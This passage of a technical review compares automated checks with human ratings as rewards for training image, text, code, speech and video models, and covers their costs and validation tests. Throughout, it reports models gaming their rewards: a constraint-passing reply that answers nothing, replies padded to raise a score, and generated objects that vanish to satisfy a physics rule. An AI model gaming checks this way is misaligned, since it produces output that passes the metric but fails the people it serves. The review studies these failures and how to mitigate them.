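Here $r$ is an image's score on one reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward over all the images in the training step. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for preference scores and 0.1 for faithfulness scores. Image A scores 1 point higher than image B on preference but 0.2 lower on faithfulness. A plain sum puts A ahead by 0.8. After normalisation, A leads by 0.5 on preference and trails by 2 on faithfulness, so B is ahead by 1.5.

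The reasoning is sound, but the measured benefit is small. In the Arena-T2I Hard project, Ban and colleagues compared a similar form of separate normalisation with a plain sum. Gemini chose the normalised version overall in 51.3% of comparisons, which could easily be chance. An automatic analysis of Gemini's written reasons found that the plain sum won 57.2% on faithfulness alone. Normalisation makes the balance between the rewards easier to control, but someone still has to choose that balance.

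### When a reward should count

The recipe counts the constraint questions only for strict prompts, a restriction called gating. When Ban and colleagues applied the constraints to every prompt, Gemini's win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena preference model, and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore. The 52.0% is lower than the 57.7% reached without any constraint questions. In one example, the ungated version removed harmless background details along with the unwanted decorations and left a flat white field. A check can therefore do harm even when its answer is correct, if the question doesn't suit the prompt.

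Gates also control the detectors for known exploits. These detectors target unrequested text and misplaced photorealism, which Ban and colleagues found among 205 failures of their first trained model. A gate switches off the photorealism detector when the prompt is for a photograph. Gating the detectors raised Gemini's win rate from 55.9% to 63.5% with the Arena preference model, but made almost no difference with PickScore.

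### A veto instead of a bonus

There are two obvious ways to use such a detector. A program can pay the generator for every image that passes, or it can take away reward from an image that fails. Ban and colleagues chose a limited form of the latter, a veto on the preference reward:

$$\bar{z}_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v \cdot \max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The veto cancels a positive preference reward, leaves a negative one unchanged, and adds no reward for an image without a detected fault.

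| Image | Preference reward | Garbled text | After the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | No | +1.5 |
| B | +1.5 | Yes | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | No | −0.5 |
| D | −0.5 | Yes | −0.5 |

A bonus for passing the checks could lead the generator to produce clean but dull images, since those would also earn it. In the experiments, the bonus did much worse than the veto. With Gemini as the judge and Arena as the preference model, the win rate was 52.6% for the bonus and 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore, the rates were 41.9% and 57.1%. The veto also did better with both preference models when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

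However, the veto only removes the gain from an exploit; it doesn't rank every exploited image below every clean one. Image B still ranks above image C if their other rewards are equal, because B keeps the preference reward of an average image.

The detectors alone also didn't improve overall results, since the version without them did about equally well. Their main benefit was that the model trained with them made different mistakes. Against the original generator, the version without detectors clearly lost on 204 prompts and the version with them on 234, but they had only 92 of these losses in common. Ban and colleagues merged the two models by averaging the changes that training had made to their weights, and the merged model reached 66.0%. Averaging two saved versions from a single training run reached 64.4%, so mixing the recipes helped only slightly.

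### What the live votes confirm

Ban and colleagues entered their models in the Arena leaderboard's blind public votes. The original FLUX.2-dev had a rating of 1132.8. The version with constraints but no detectors reached 1190.3, and the merged model reached 1202.1. A difference of $\Delta$ Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

The merged model's 69-point lead over the original therefore means that people would choose its image about 60% of the time. The margins are about 14 points on the original's rating and 13 on the merged model's, so the plausible range is roughly 57% to 62%. Gemini's estimate was 66.0% and GPT-5.4's was 57.2%, but those judges compared the two models directly on a fixed set of prompts, whereas the ratings come from votes comparing each model with many others.

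The votes show that the whole recipe improved the generator, but not which parts were responsible. People didn't vote on the versions trained only on faithfulness or only on preference, so the evidence that the combination beats either one alone comes from AI judges. The merged model's 12-point lead over the unmerged one is smaller than the margin of error.

The AI-judged win rates are probably somewhat too high. For each recipe, Gemini compared five saved versions with the original generator on 1,000 prompts, and Ban and colleagues reported the best version's win rate on those same prompts. They also trained each recipe with only one random seed, so a small difference between recipes might disappear if they repeated the training.

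The researchers also have a conflict of interest, because all of them are affiliated with Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the leaderboard. The blind voting limits how much this could affect the result. The preference model was also trained on earlier votes from the same leaderboard, so the recipe was fitted to the tastes of Arena's visitors, and other people may like the results less.

The rating of a second generator, Ideogram-4, rose less, from 1204 to 1223.5, an expected win rate of about 53% over the original. Training on preferences damaged its lettering, so Ban and colleagues added an OCR reward to every version. For this reward, a VLM transcribes the text in the image without seeing the prompt, which should make it less likely to read a misspelt word as the one requested. The version trained on only the Arena preference model and the OCR reward won 26.6% of comparisons against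 the original, according to Gemini. The judges disagreed about the version that added the faithfulness checklist, which won 40.1% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.9% according to GPT-5.4. Both judges preferred the version with constraints to the original.

### Which qualities developers leave to checks

Published reports on image generators describe developers choosing a similar division of labour, but don't include tests of each choice on people. The table lists two examples.

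| Generator | Trained with checks | Trained with human labels, or models that learned from them |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | Lettering and object counts | Following instructions, avoiding an artificial look, aesthetics |
| MammothModa2 | Lettering, GenEval's object requirements, fit to the prompt | Human preference, aesthetics, overall quality |

*Z-Image* uses automatically labelled pairs only for objective qualities because consistent pairs for style and beauty were hard to obtain in large numbers.

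*MammothModa2* (2025), from ByteDance, instead uses a weighted sum of all its rewards. The finished model scored 0.87 on GenEval overall but only 0.63 on its counting prompts, even though GenEval was one of the rewards. Including a check in the rewards evidently does not guarantee that the model will do well on every skill the check covers.

People can also shape the training images before any reward is used. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers used human annotation to build a fine-tuning set of clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic images. They then trained the model on preference pairs, followed by a small round of reinforcement learning with a reward model.

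Some developers now use learned judges for nearly everything. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes four separately trained vision-language models, which score fit to the prompt, aesthetics, lettering and naturalness. The prompt judge uses a checklist of requirements, and the aesthetic judge began as a model that compares two images. The naturalness judge checks for signs that an image is synthetic, such as plastic-looking textures and implausibly even lighting.

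An artificial look is a known side effect of training on preferences. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a muted, recognisably AI-generated style after training on PickScore alone. The researchers thought the style improved when training also used a VLM's answer to whether the image matched its caption, but they did not base this on a vote.

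## Is the division the same for text, speech and video?

Developers of image models tend to use automated checks for lettering and object counts, and human choices for style. Text, speech and video also have some requirements that a program can test and some qualities that it can't, but the testable part makes up a very different share of what people want.

### Right answers and word counts

Mathematics suits automatic checks best, because a problem usually has one right answer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used such checks as rewards for solving mathematics problems and following format instructions. The best-known test of format instructions is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words".

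A correct answer is most of what a person wants from a mathematics problem, but few people value a format constraint, such as a length of 450 words, for its own sake. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained a model on format constraints alone. They started from the same version of the eight-billion-parameter model that Lambert and colleagues had trained with both kinds of reward, so the results are roughly comparable. In the table, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFBench tests 58 newer types of constraint. AlpacaEval is the percentage of chat comparisons a model wins, as judged by a language model.

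| Training reward | GSM8K | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3 | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Mathematics and constraints (Tülu 3) | 87.6 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Constraints only | 83.2 | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and a preference model | | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The Tülu 3 rewards improved all four scores a little. Training on constraints alone raised the IFEval score by 11 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12. One prompt included a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response also had to contain at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several unrelated keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model didn't answer the question and printed the highlighted keywords over and over.

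Pyatkin and colleagues then added a preference model. A reply that earned any reward for meeting its constraints gained a point if the preference model scored it above 7, roughly the average, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost most of the gain on IFBench.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required exactly five numbers in the reply. The model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes the check. Language models acting as judges gave this reply 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for its reply to the same question without the constraint. The researchers also trained five smaller models on constraint checks. Their average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while the average quality of their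 replies fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

A stronger KL penalty did not solve this. In tests on one model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left the constraint score at 23.0, barely above the starting 22.2. Yoon and colleagues instead measured how predictable each reply would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. Before training, they had the model write one reply with the constraint and one without, and used the predictability of these two replies as limits. A reply that met a constraint earned a small bonus if its predictability fell between the limits, and no reward if it was above the upper one. The upper limit matters because rewarding predictability directly made replies long and repetitive. With both limits, the average constraint score across the five models reached 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.59.

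Some loss of quality may be unavoidable. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be worse, and a user who insists on that rule presumably accepts this. But the replies that newly passed the checks lost 2.05 points of quality with the ordinary reward and only 0.28 with the limits, which suggests much of the loss is avoidable. The comparison isn't exact, because the model trained with limits met fewer constraints and may have met the easier ones. All these quality scores also come from language models, so they don't show how much human users would mind.

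### Code that passes its tests

Human reviewers may find problems in code that automatic tests miss, even though the tests programmers already write make code seem almost as easy to check as mathematics. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to add to the project.

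Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the task correctly. The staff estimated that the four would need 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete a task. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

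METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is stronger evidence. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses the projects' own tests to check whether a change solves a reported problem.

Maintainers also disagree about good code. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected changes were badly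 written or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

The tests rarely rejected good code. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 of the reported problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one. A failed test is therefore a good reason to discard code, but a passed test isn't enough to accept it. GenEval's detector, in contrast, errs mostly by rejecting good images.

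This gap does not show that the models exploited the tests. In the 2025 study the model couldn't see the tests, and the faults mostly concerned things that tests don't measure. METR also points out that the models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback. It adds that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

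### Criteria written by physicians

Automated checking can extend to questions without a single right answer if experts write down what a good reply should contain. For the medical conversations in HealthBench, physicians write the criteria, such as advice the reply should give or avoid, and GPT-4.1 grades each reply against them.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by physicians who had done the same grading, and reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro F1 averages the separate F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, even though physicians gave that verdict 77% of the time.

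*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, repeated the test on a sample and obtained a score of 0.707. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time in both cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) made a smaller comparison for a Japanese version of the benchmark and found that automatic graders agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other, with F1 scores of about 0.67 and 0.73 respectively.

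Physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked necessary information or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas could explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement this way.

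The agreement figures also leave out most of the criteria in use, because the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. In the study of Google's answers, physicians wrote 85% of the 41,180 criteria each for a single conversation, and GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at judging these. Criteria about what to avoid cover only the mistakes that physicians foresaw, much as an image checklist can't list every unwanted object.

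### Clear words in a flat voice

The obvious check for synthetic speech is to transcribe it with speech recognition software and compare the transcript with the intended text. The character error rate measures the mismatch as the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the intended text. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice on a reward that combined this error rate with a measure of how probable the words were. The reward did not measure prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech.

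They also trained the original voice on human choices instead. In each of three rounds, people compared 200 pairs of recordings from the latest version, and direct preference optimisation moved the model towards the ones they preferred. To evaluate the results, 27 listeners cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow.

| Version | Character error rate | Elo rating from listeners |
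|---|---|---|
| Original voice | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| Transcription and voice similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human choices, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human choices, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human choices, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The transcription reward produced the fewest errors, but listeners liked its voice least. Its Elo rating implies that they would prefer the original about 91% of the time. Pitch measurements confirmed that the voice had become more monotonous. Adding a reward for resembling the target speaker often made the model fail to stop at the end of a sentence.

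Shin and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a few hundred human choices can restore natural delivery. The preference training started from the original voice, so it avoided the flat delivery but didn't repair a voice that already had it. Only round 2, after 400 pairs in total, beat the original, and its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. With nine systems sharing 596 votes, that lead could easily be chance. Listeners also judged only pitch and flow, so the votes don't show how they would weigh a more natural voice against extra errors.

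Researchers have also built models that predict how natural speech sounds. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, found that these models mainly detect defects. One of them, SCOREQ, chose the recording listeners preferred in 91% of pairs from older, often flawed systems, but in only 50% of pairs from four commercial systems. Listeners also often disagreed with each other about the commercial recordings. When the researchers randomly split the 15 listeners for each pair into two groups, the majorities in the two groups preferred the same recording only 53% of the time.

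Using SCOREQ as the reward made the speech much worse. The SCOREQ score rose almost to the maximum while the recordings filled up with padding, even with a KL penalty. In a test with 30 listeners, the Elo rating fell from 2098 to 1675. Rewarding an equal mixture of transcription accuracy and two other predictors avoided this damage and raised the rating to 2125, but the margins of error are about 100 points, so this isn't a measurable improvement over 2098.

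Developers still use transcription rewards where models get words wrong. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) uses one for long, repetitive sentences and tongue twisters, together with a reward for voice similarity. Other developers try to check more of the delivery automatically. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for emphasis. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) rewards a suitable speaking style, but sets the whole reward to zero if the transcription error exceeds a limit. This prevents the model from becoming more expressive at the expense of intelligibility.

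### Objects that fall correctly or disappear

Video adds motion, and some motion follows known laws. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a video generator on five simple movements: falling, two kinds of throw, and sliding up or down a ramp. In each case, the object's acceleration should stay constant, so its velocity should change by the same amount from one frame to the next. The penalty for breaking this rule is

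$$\left\| v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} \right\|^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the velocity at frame $t$. A learned model estimates it from optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between frames. The table applies the formula to hypothetical speeds in pixels per frame.

| Motion | Three successive speeds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up steadily | 2, 5, 8 | 0 |
| Suddenly stops speeding up | 2, 5, 5 | 9 |
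| Drifts at constant speed | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| Stands still or has vanished | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The rule therefore doesn't require an object to fall. An apple that accelerates steadily upwards would pass, and so would an empty scene. When Le and colleagues trained on this rule alone, objects did begin to vanish. They prevented this with a second reward, which compares the appearance of each frame with a simulated video of the same scene. The next table shows how this training changed the errors in the object's motion.

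| Reward | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion rule only | −3.9% | −2.0% | −23.8% |
| Appearance only | +1.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Both | −12.4% | −5.9% | −8.5% |

The version that made objects disappear had by far the largest drop in acceleration error, and its other errors also fell. Someone who looked only at the automatic measures would have seen an improvement. The researchers show the failure in the videos, but they report no human ratings, so it is unclear whether viewers find the final version more realistic.

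The combined reward also reduced errors for faster throws and steeper ramps than those in training, so the generator did more than memorise the examples. But the method assumes a fixed camera and a still background, and the appearance reward needs a simulated video of each scene. The motion rule has no exception for collisions. An object dropped from 1.5 metres lands after about 0.55 seconds, while the clips last two seconds, so the rule could penalise even a correct landing.

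### How much is left to improve

In mathematics, the right answer is nearly all that people want. A student may also want a clear explanation, which checking the answer doesn't measure, but even a clear explanation is much less useful if the answer is wrong. Tests cover a large part of what people want from code, though a maintainer also needs to be able to read and change it. Checking for a word count or constant acceleration covers far less, and a model can pass either check with an output that nobody wants.

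The share that a verifier can cover also depends on how good the model already is. The Korean voice got about 97% of characters right before training, so getting the rest right could improve it only slightly, while training could still change its whole delivery. For a voice that garbles every tenth word, the same check would cover much more of what listeners care about. Likewise, once an image generator draws the right objects and spells the sign correctly, checking for those things can improve it only slightly.

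## What do checks and human ratings cost?

A check that covers only part of what people want can still be worth using if it is much cheaper than asking them. The comparison has to include more than the price of a single verdict, because training has to wait for every verdict and people do much of the work of building and testing verifiers.

### One training run, rated by people

In the post-training recipe by Ban and colleagues, the generator draws 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every step. Over 150 steps, that makes

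$$48 \times 24 \times 150 = 172{,}800 \text{ images}$$

Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to judge an image and earns \$85 an hour, the wage that Hu and colleagues paid professional annotators for Multimodal RewardBench 2. Rating every image once would take 1,440 hours, about nine months of full-time work, and cost \$122,400. Using three raters per image would cost \$367,200.

Other projects paid much less. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) paid people about \$10 an hour to test its automatic evaluators. Ghosh and colleagues spent \$3,600 on 6,000 annotations for GenEval, or \$0.60 each including the crowdsourcing platform's fees. Their annotators earned about \$15 an hour, and each annotation took one to two minutes because it involved a series of questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) paid \$0.02 per multiple-choice question, based on a wage of \$16 an hour, which an annotator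 would earn only by answering a question every 4.5 seconds.

The table gives the cost of the training run at these prices. The third row is based on 18.2 questions per image, the average number in Ban and colleagues' faithfulness checklists.

| Basis | Price per image | Price of the run |
|---|---|---|
| \$85 an hour, 30 seconds per image | \$0.71 | \$122,400 |
| GenEval's price per annotation | \$0.60 | \$103,700 |
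| \$0.02 per question, 18.2 questions | \$0.36 | \$62,900 |
| \$10 an hour, 30 seconds per image | \$0.08 | \$14,400 |

At the lowest price, a well-funded developer could pay people to rate every image. The delay would be harder to accept, because the generator can't start the next training step until it has the rewards from the previous one. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports how long crowd workers took to rate three sets of images. The last two columns of the table show how long training would pause for ratings at the same speeds.

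| Ratings collected | Time taken | Wait per step | Wait for 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1.7 hours | 49 minutes | 5 days |
| 15,000 | 30 hours | 2.3 hours | 14 days |
| 16,044 | 48 hours | 3.4 hours | 22 days |

Waiting also costs money if the computers stay reserved. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on 32 GPUs. At an assumed rent of \$4 per GPU per hour, keeping them idle for 14 days would add about \$43,000.

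The delay depends mainly on how often training needs new ratings. Shin and colleagues' Korean call-centre voice needed only three rounds of 200 comparisons each. At \$0.71 per comparison, the 600 comparisons would cost about \$425, and training would pause for human ratings three times instead of 150.

### The same run, scored by a model

A VLM is cheaper than a human rater, but running it can take more GPUs than training the generator. In the Arena-T2I Hard project, Ban and colleagues typically ran the VLM that answered the checklists on 40 H200 GPUs. They trained the generators on 8 or 16 H200s.

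Suppose a model running on one GPU, again at \$4 an hour, takes ten seconds to answer the whole checklist for an image. The next table compares it with a person and with a smaller model, such as an object detector or text reader. All times per image are assumptions.

| Evaluator | Time per image | Total work | Price of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, one overall rating | 30 seconds | 1,440 hours | \$122,400 |
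| VLM, whole checklist | 10 seconds | 480 GPU-hours | \$1,920 |
| Detector or text reader | 0.5 seconds | 24 GPU-hours | \$96 |

With 40 GPUs in parallel, the VLM would score each step's 1,152 images in about five minutes and the whole run in 12 hours. The pixel programs that Li and colleagues wrote for coloured shapes don't need a GPU.

The \$1,920 covers only the time the VLM spends answering. If the developers keep all 40 GPUs reserved while the generator generates outputs and trains, they pay \$160 an hour. At that rate, the GPUs would cost as much as the human ratings after 32 days if rating costs \$85 an hour, but after less than four days if it costs \$10 an hour. A slow run that uses its GPUs poorly could therefore cost more than low-paid human raters.

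A larger VLM is not always better value. Ban and colleagues compared three VLMs' answers to 1,810 questions with one annotator's. Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 49% of the unmet requirements, while the smaller but newer Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Flash each recognised more than 80%.

### One call or many

The number of calls to the VLM also affects the price. Asking every checklist question separately would require about 3.1 million calls during the training run for faithfulness alone. Sending each image's questions together reduces this to 172,800. This also saves computation, because the VLM processes each image once instead of 18 times, but computation falls by less than the number of calls because the VLM still has to write all the answers.

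In Ban and colleagues' test, the two methods gave the same answer to 93.8% of questions on average, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The program can also save calls by skipping questions that depend on a failed one. In the earlier example of the missing red cup, it can skip three of the six questions, but the number of calls saved depends on how it asks the questions.

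| How the program asks | Calls without skipping | Calls with skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 6 | 3 |
| One level of dependencies at a time | 2 | 2 |
| All questions at once | 1 | 1 |

In their later recipe, Ban and colleagues asked the questions one level at a time. In the example, this method still needs two calls, but the second contains one question instead of four. It saves a whole call only if every question at a level depends on something that failed.

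The program can't skip questions that don't depend on other questions. In the training prompts, these made up 6.9 of the 18.5 questions on average. Skipping could therefore remove at most 63% of the questions, and only for an image that contained none of the requested objects.

### The human labour inside a verifier

These prices don't include the human work that went into building the verifier. For TextPecker, which detects malformed letters, Zhu and colleagues had annotators label 559,600 text boxes and 131,100 whole images. The annotators corrected transcriptions produced by OCR software and marked the flawed characters.

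The boxes probably come from the same images, so counting only the boxes avoids double-counting some of the work. If each box took ten seconds, the annotators worked for about 1,550 hours, slightly longer than it would take to rate every image in the training run once. At \$85 an hour, that would cost \$132,000.

The difference is that developers can use the finished verifier again. If $F$ is the cost of the human labour, $c_h$ the price of a human rating and $c_v$ the price of an automatic one, the verifier becomes cheaper after

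$$n = \frac{F}{c_h - c_v}$$

images. With $c_h$ at 71 cents and $c_v$ at about 1 cent, TextPecker would pay for its labels after roughly 190,000 images, a little more than one training run. This comparison favours the verifier, because a person could judge the whole picture in that time and TextPecker judges only the text.

Testing a verifier takes less labour than building one like TextPecker, but developers have to repeat the tests. Kamath and colleagues used 23,226 human labels to audit GenEval. At 30 seconds per label, that is 194 hours of work, which costs about \$16,500. If a verifier passed such an audit, developers would recover this cost after 21 training steps.

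New generators and new evaluators require new human labels. *DynEval* (2026) needed human annotations to test its automatic evaluator on current images. People annotated 3,200 images that four recent models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and FLUX.2-dev, generated from the GenEval 2 prompts.

Automation also saves the labour of writing questions. A language model wrote the 182,230 faithfulness questions for Ban and colleagues' recipe. At 30 seconds per question, a person would have needed 1,519 hours to write them, longer than it would take to rate the run's images. The saving is partly due to nobody having checked the questions. Reviewing one in a hundred at the same speed would take about 15 hours.

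Using fewer prompts would reduce this work further. Ban and colleagues also trained a version on 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000, with PickScore as the preference model. With Gemini as the judge, its win rate against the original generator was 56.6%, compared with 58.1% for the full set. The drop was larger with GPT-5.4 as the judge, from 61.1% to 55.5%, so the smaller set may not be enough.

### What more votes buy

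The preference model required the most human labour. Ban and colleagues trained theirs on more than five million votes, which visitors to the Arena leaderboard cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from over 100 generators. These visitors are unpaid, but at 30 seconds a vote and \$85 an hour, 5.6 million votes would take about 46,700 hours and cost \$4 million, as much as rating every image in 32 training runs.

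The table shows how the trained generator's win rate, as judged by Gemini, rises with the number of votes used to train the preference model. The last column gives the number of additional votes per additional percentage point of win rate.

| Votes | Win rate | Price at \$0.71 per vote | Extra votes per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% | \$7,100 | |
| 100,000 | 60.7% | \$71,000 | 13,000 |
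| 500,000 | 61.1% | \$354,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% | \$4.0 million | 1,600,000 |

The first 100,000 votes bring most of the gain, and later improvements require far more votes. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the 95% interval for the highest win rate runs from 61.7% to 66.6%, and the other intervals should be about as wide. The difference in win rate between 100,000 and 500,000 votes could easily be due to chance.

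The first row probably understates what 10,000 votes can do. The smaller preference models were saved during a single pass through the data, and each update used about 1,000 votes, so the model with 10,000 votes had received only about ten updates. A developer who had only those votes would normally train on them several times.

The source and use of the votes also matter. PickScore is free to download and learned from about a tenth as many votes as the Arena model, a difference of five million. In the recipe with constraints but no exploit detectors, the Arena model gave a clearly higher win rate when Gemini was the judge, but PickScore gave the higher rate when GPT-5.4 was.

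More votes did not guarantee a better reward in the Arena-T2I Hard project either. HPSv3 learned from about twice as many comparisons as PickScore. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each model as the only reward. With Gemini again as the judge, the HPSv3 version won 32.9% of comparisons with the original generator, and the PickScore version 52.2%. The two preference models also differ in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of votes, but a developer can't judge a preference model by its dataset size.

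### When people are affordable

Evaluating a finished model takes far fewer verdicts than training one. Comparing two generators on 1,000 prompts would cost about \$700 with one vote per prompt at \$0.71, or \$2,100 with three. Ban and colleagues compared five saved versions of each recipe with the original generator, which would take 5,000 votes per recipe, or about \$3,500. A developer could use a VLM to choose the best version and pay people only for the final comparison.

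Published budgets are of the same order of magnitude. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* reports spending \$13,433.55 on human annotation, with five annotators per sample. For *SLVMEval* (2026), which tests evaluators of long videos, 736 crowd workers in Japan compared 3,793 pairs of videos for about \$2,685. That is \$0.71 per pair, the same as the assumed price of an image rating at \$85 an hour. The workers earned much less per hour, but each comparison took longer because they had to watch both videos.

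Careful evaluation costs more per usable result. Hu and colleagues collected about 17,700 judgments on 5,900 pairs of outputs from three generative tasks, then kept only 3,000 pairs on which people agreed clearly enough, so each pair they kept required about six judgments. At 30 seconds per judgment, that is \$4.18 per pair. The real cost was probably higher because the annotators also assessed each output against several criteria.

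## How can one test whether a check may replace raters?

Agreement between a verifier and human raters depends on the generator, the prompts and the wording of the questions, so a published agreement figure isn't enough to show that the verifier can replace raters on a new task. The developer needs some human labels from that task. The alternative annotator test uses these labels to check whether the verifier's individual verdicts are about as good as a rater's, which matters most for labelling data. Prediction-powered inference uses them to correct a pass rate, which matters for evaluating a finished model. A verifier that does well on both may still be unsafe as a training reward.

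### Comparing the verifier with one rater at a time

People disagree with each other, so no fixed level of agreement is high enough for every task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the verifier with the raters it would replace. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs. For yes/no verdicts, it works like this:

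1. Leave out one rater, say Anna.
2. For each output, calculate what share of the remaining raters agree with Anna, and what share agree with the verifier.
3. Let $\rho_v$ be the share of outputs on which the verifier matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and $\rho_h$ the share on which Anna matches them at least as well as the verifier does. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho_v > \rho_h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the verifier's lower cost. If the result is statistically significant, the verifier wins against Anna.
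5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The verifier passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Anna and the verifier tie on 85 of 100 images, the verifier is closer to the other raters on 7, and Anna is closer on 8. Then $\rho_v$ is 0.92 and $\rho_h$ is 0.93. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.01, so the verifier passes the test if its results against the other raters are similar.

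Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because expert labels cost the most. These values are conventions. In their experiments, nearly every model failed when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3, so a developer should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

In one experiment, four models scored features of skin lesions in photographs, such as asymmetry and the number of colours. Six trained students had scored the same images.

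| Model | Correlation with the students' scores | Students it won against |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0 of 6 |

The correlations were similar, but two models passed and two failed. When the researchers tested each feature separately, all four passed on colour but had trouble with shape. A developer should therefore test each skill separately, because a verifier might be fit to replace raters on only some of them.

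### When a pass means little

The basic test is too lenient when most outputs are good. Suppose three experts agree perfectly and accept 92 of 100 images. A program that accepts everything ties with each expert on 92 images and loses on 8, so it trails by 0.08. It passes because the test allows a gap of 0.2 when the raters are experts.

Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and propose giving more weight to outputs with the rarer verdict. In the example, the eight bad images together would then count as much as the 92 good ones. The program's $\rho_v$ would fall to 0.5 while the experts' $\rho_h$ would stay at 1, so the program would fail the test. Developers testing a check on a strong image generator should use this weighted version.

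The original test also needs the same people to label many of the same outputs, which crowdsourced projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how well the labels in each set of three agree. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. About 100 outputs are often enough.

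On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the new test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt.

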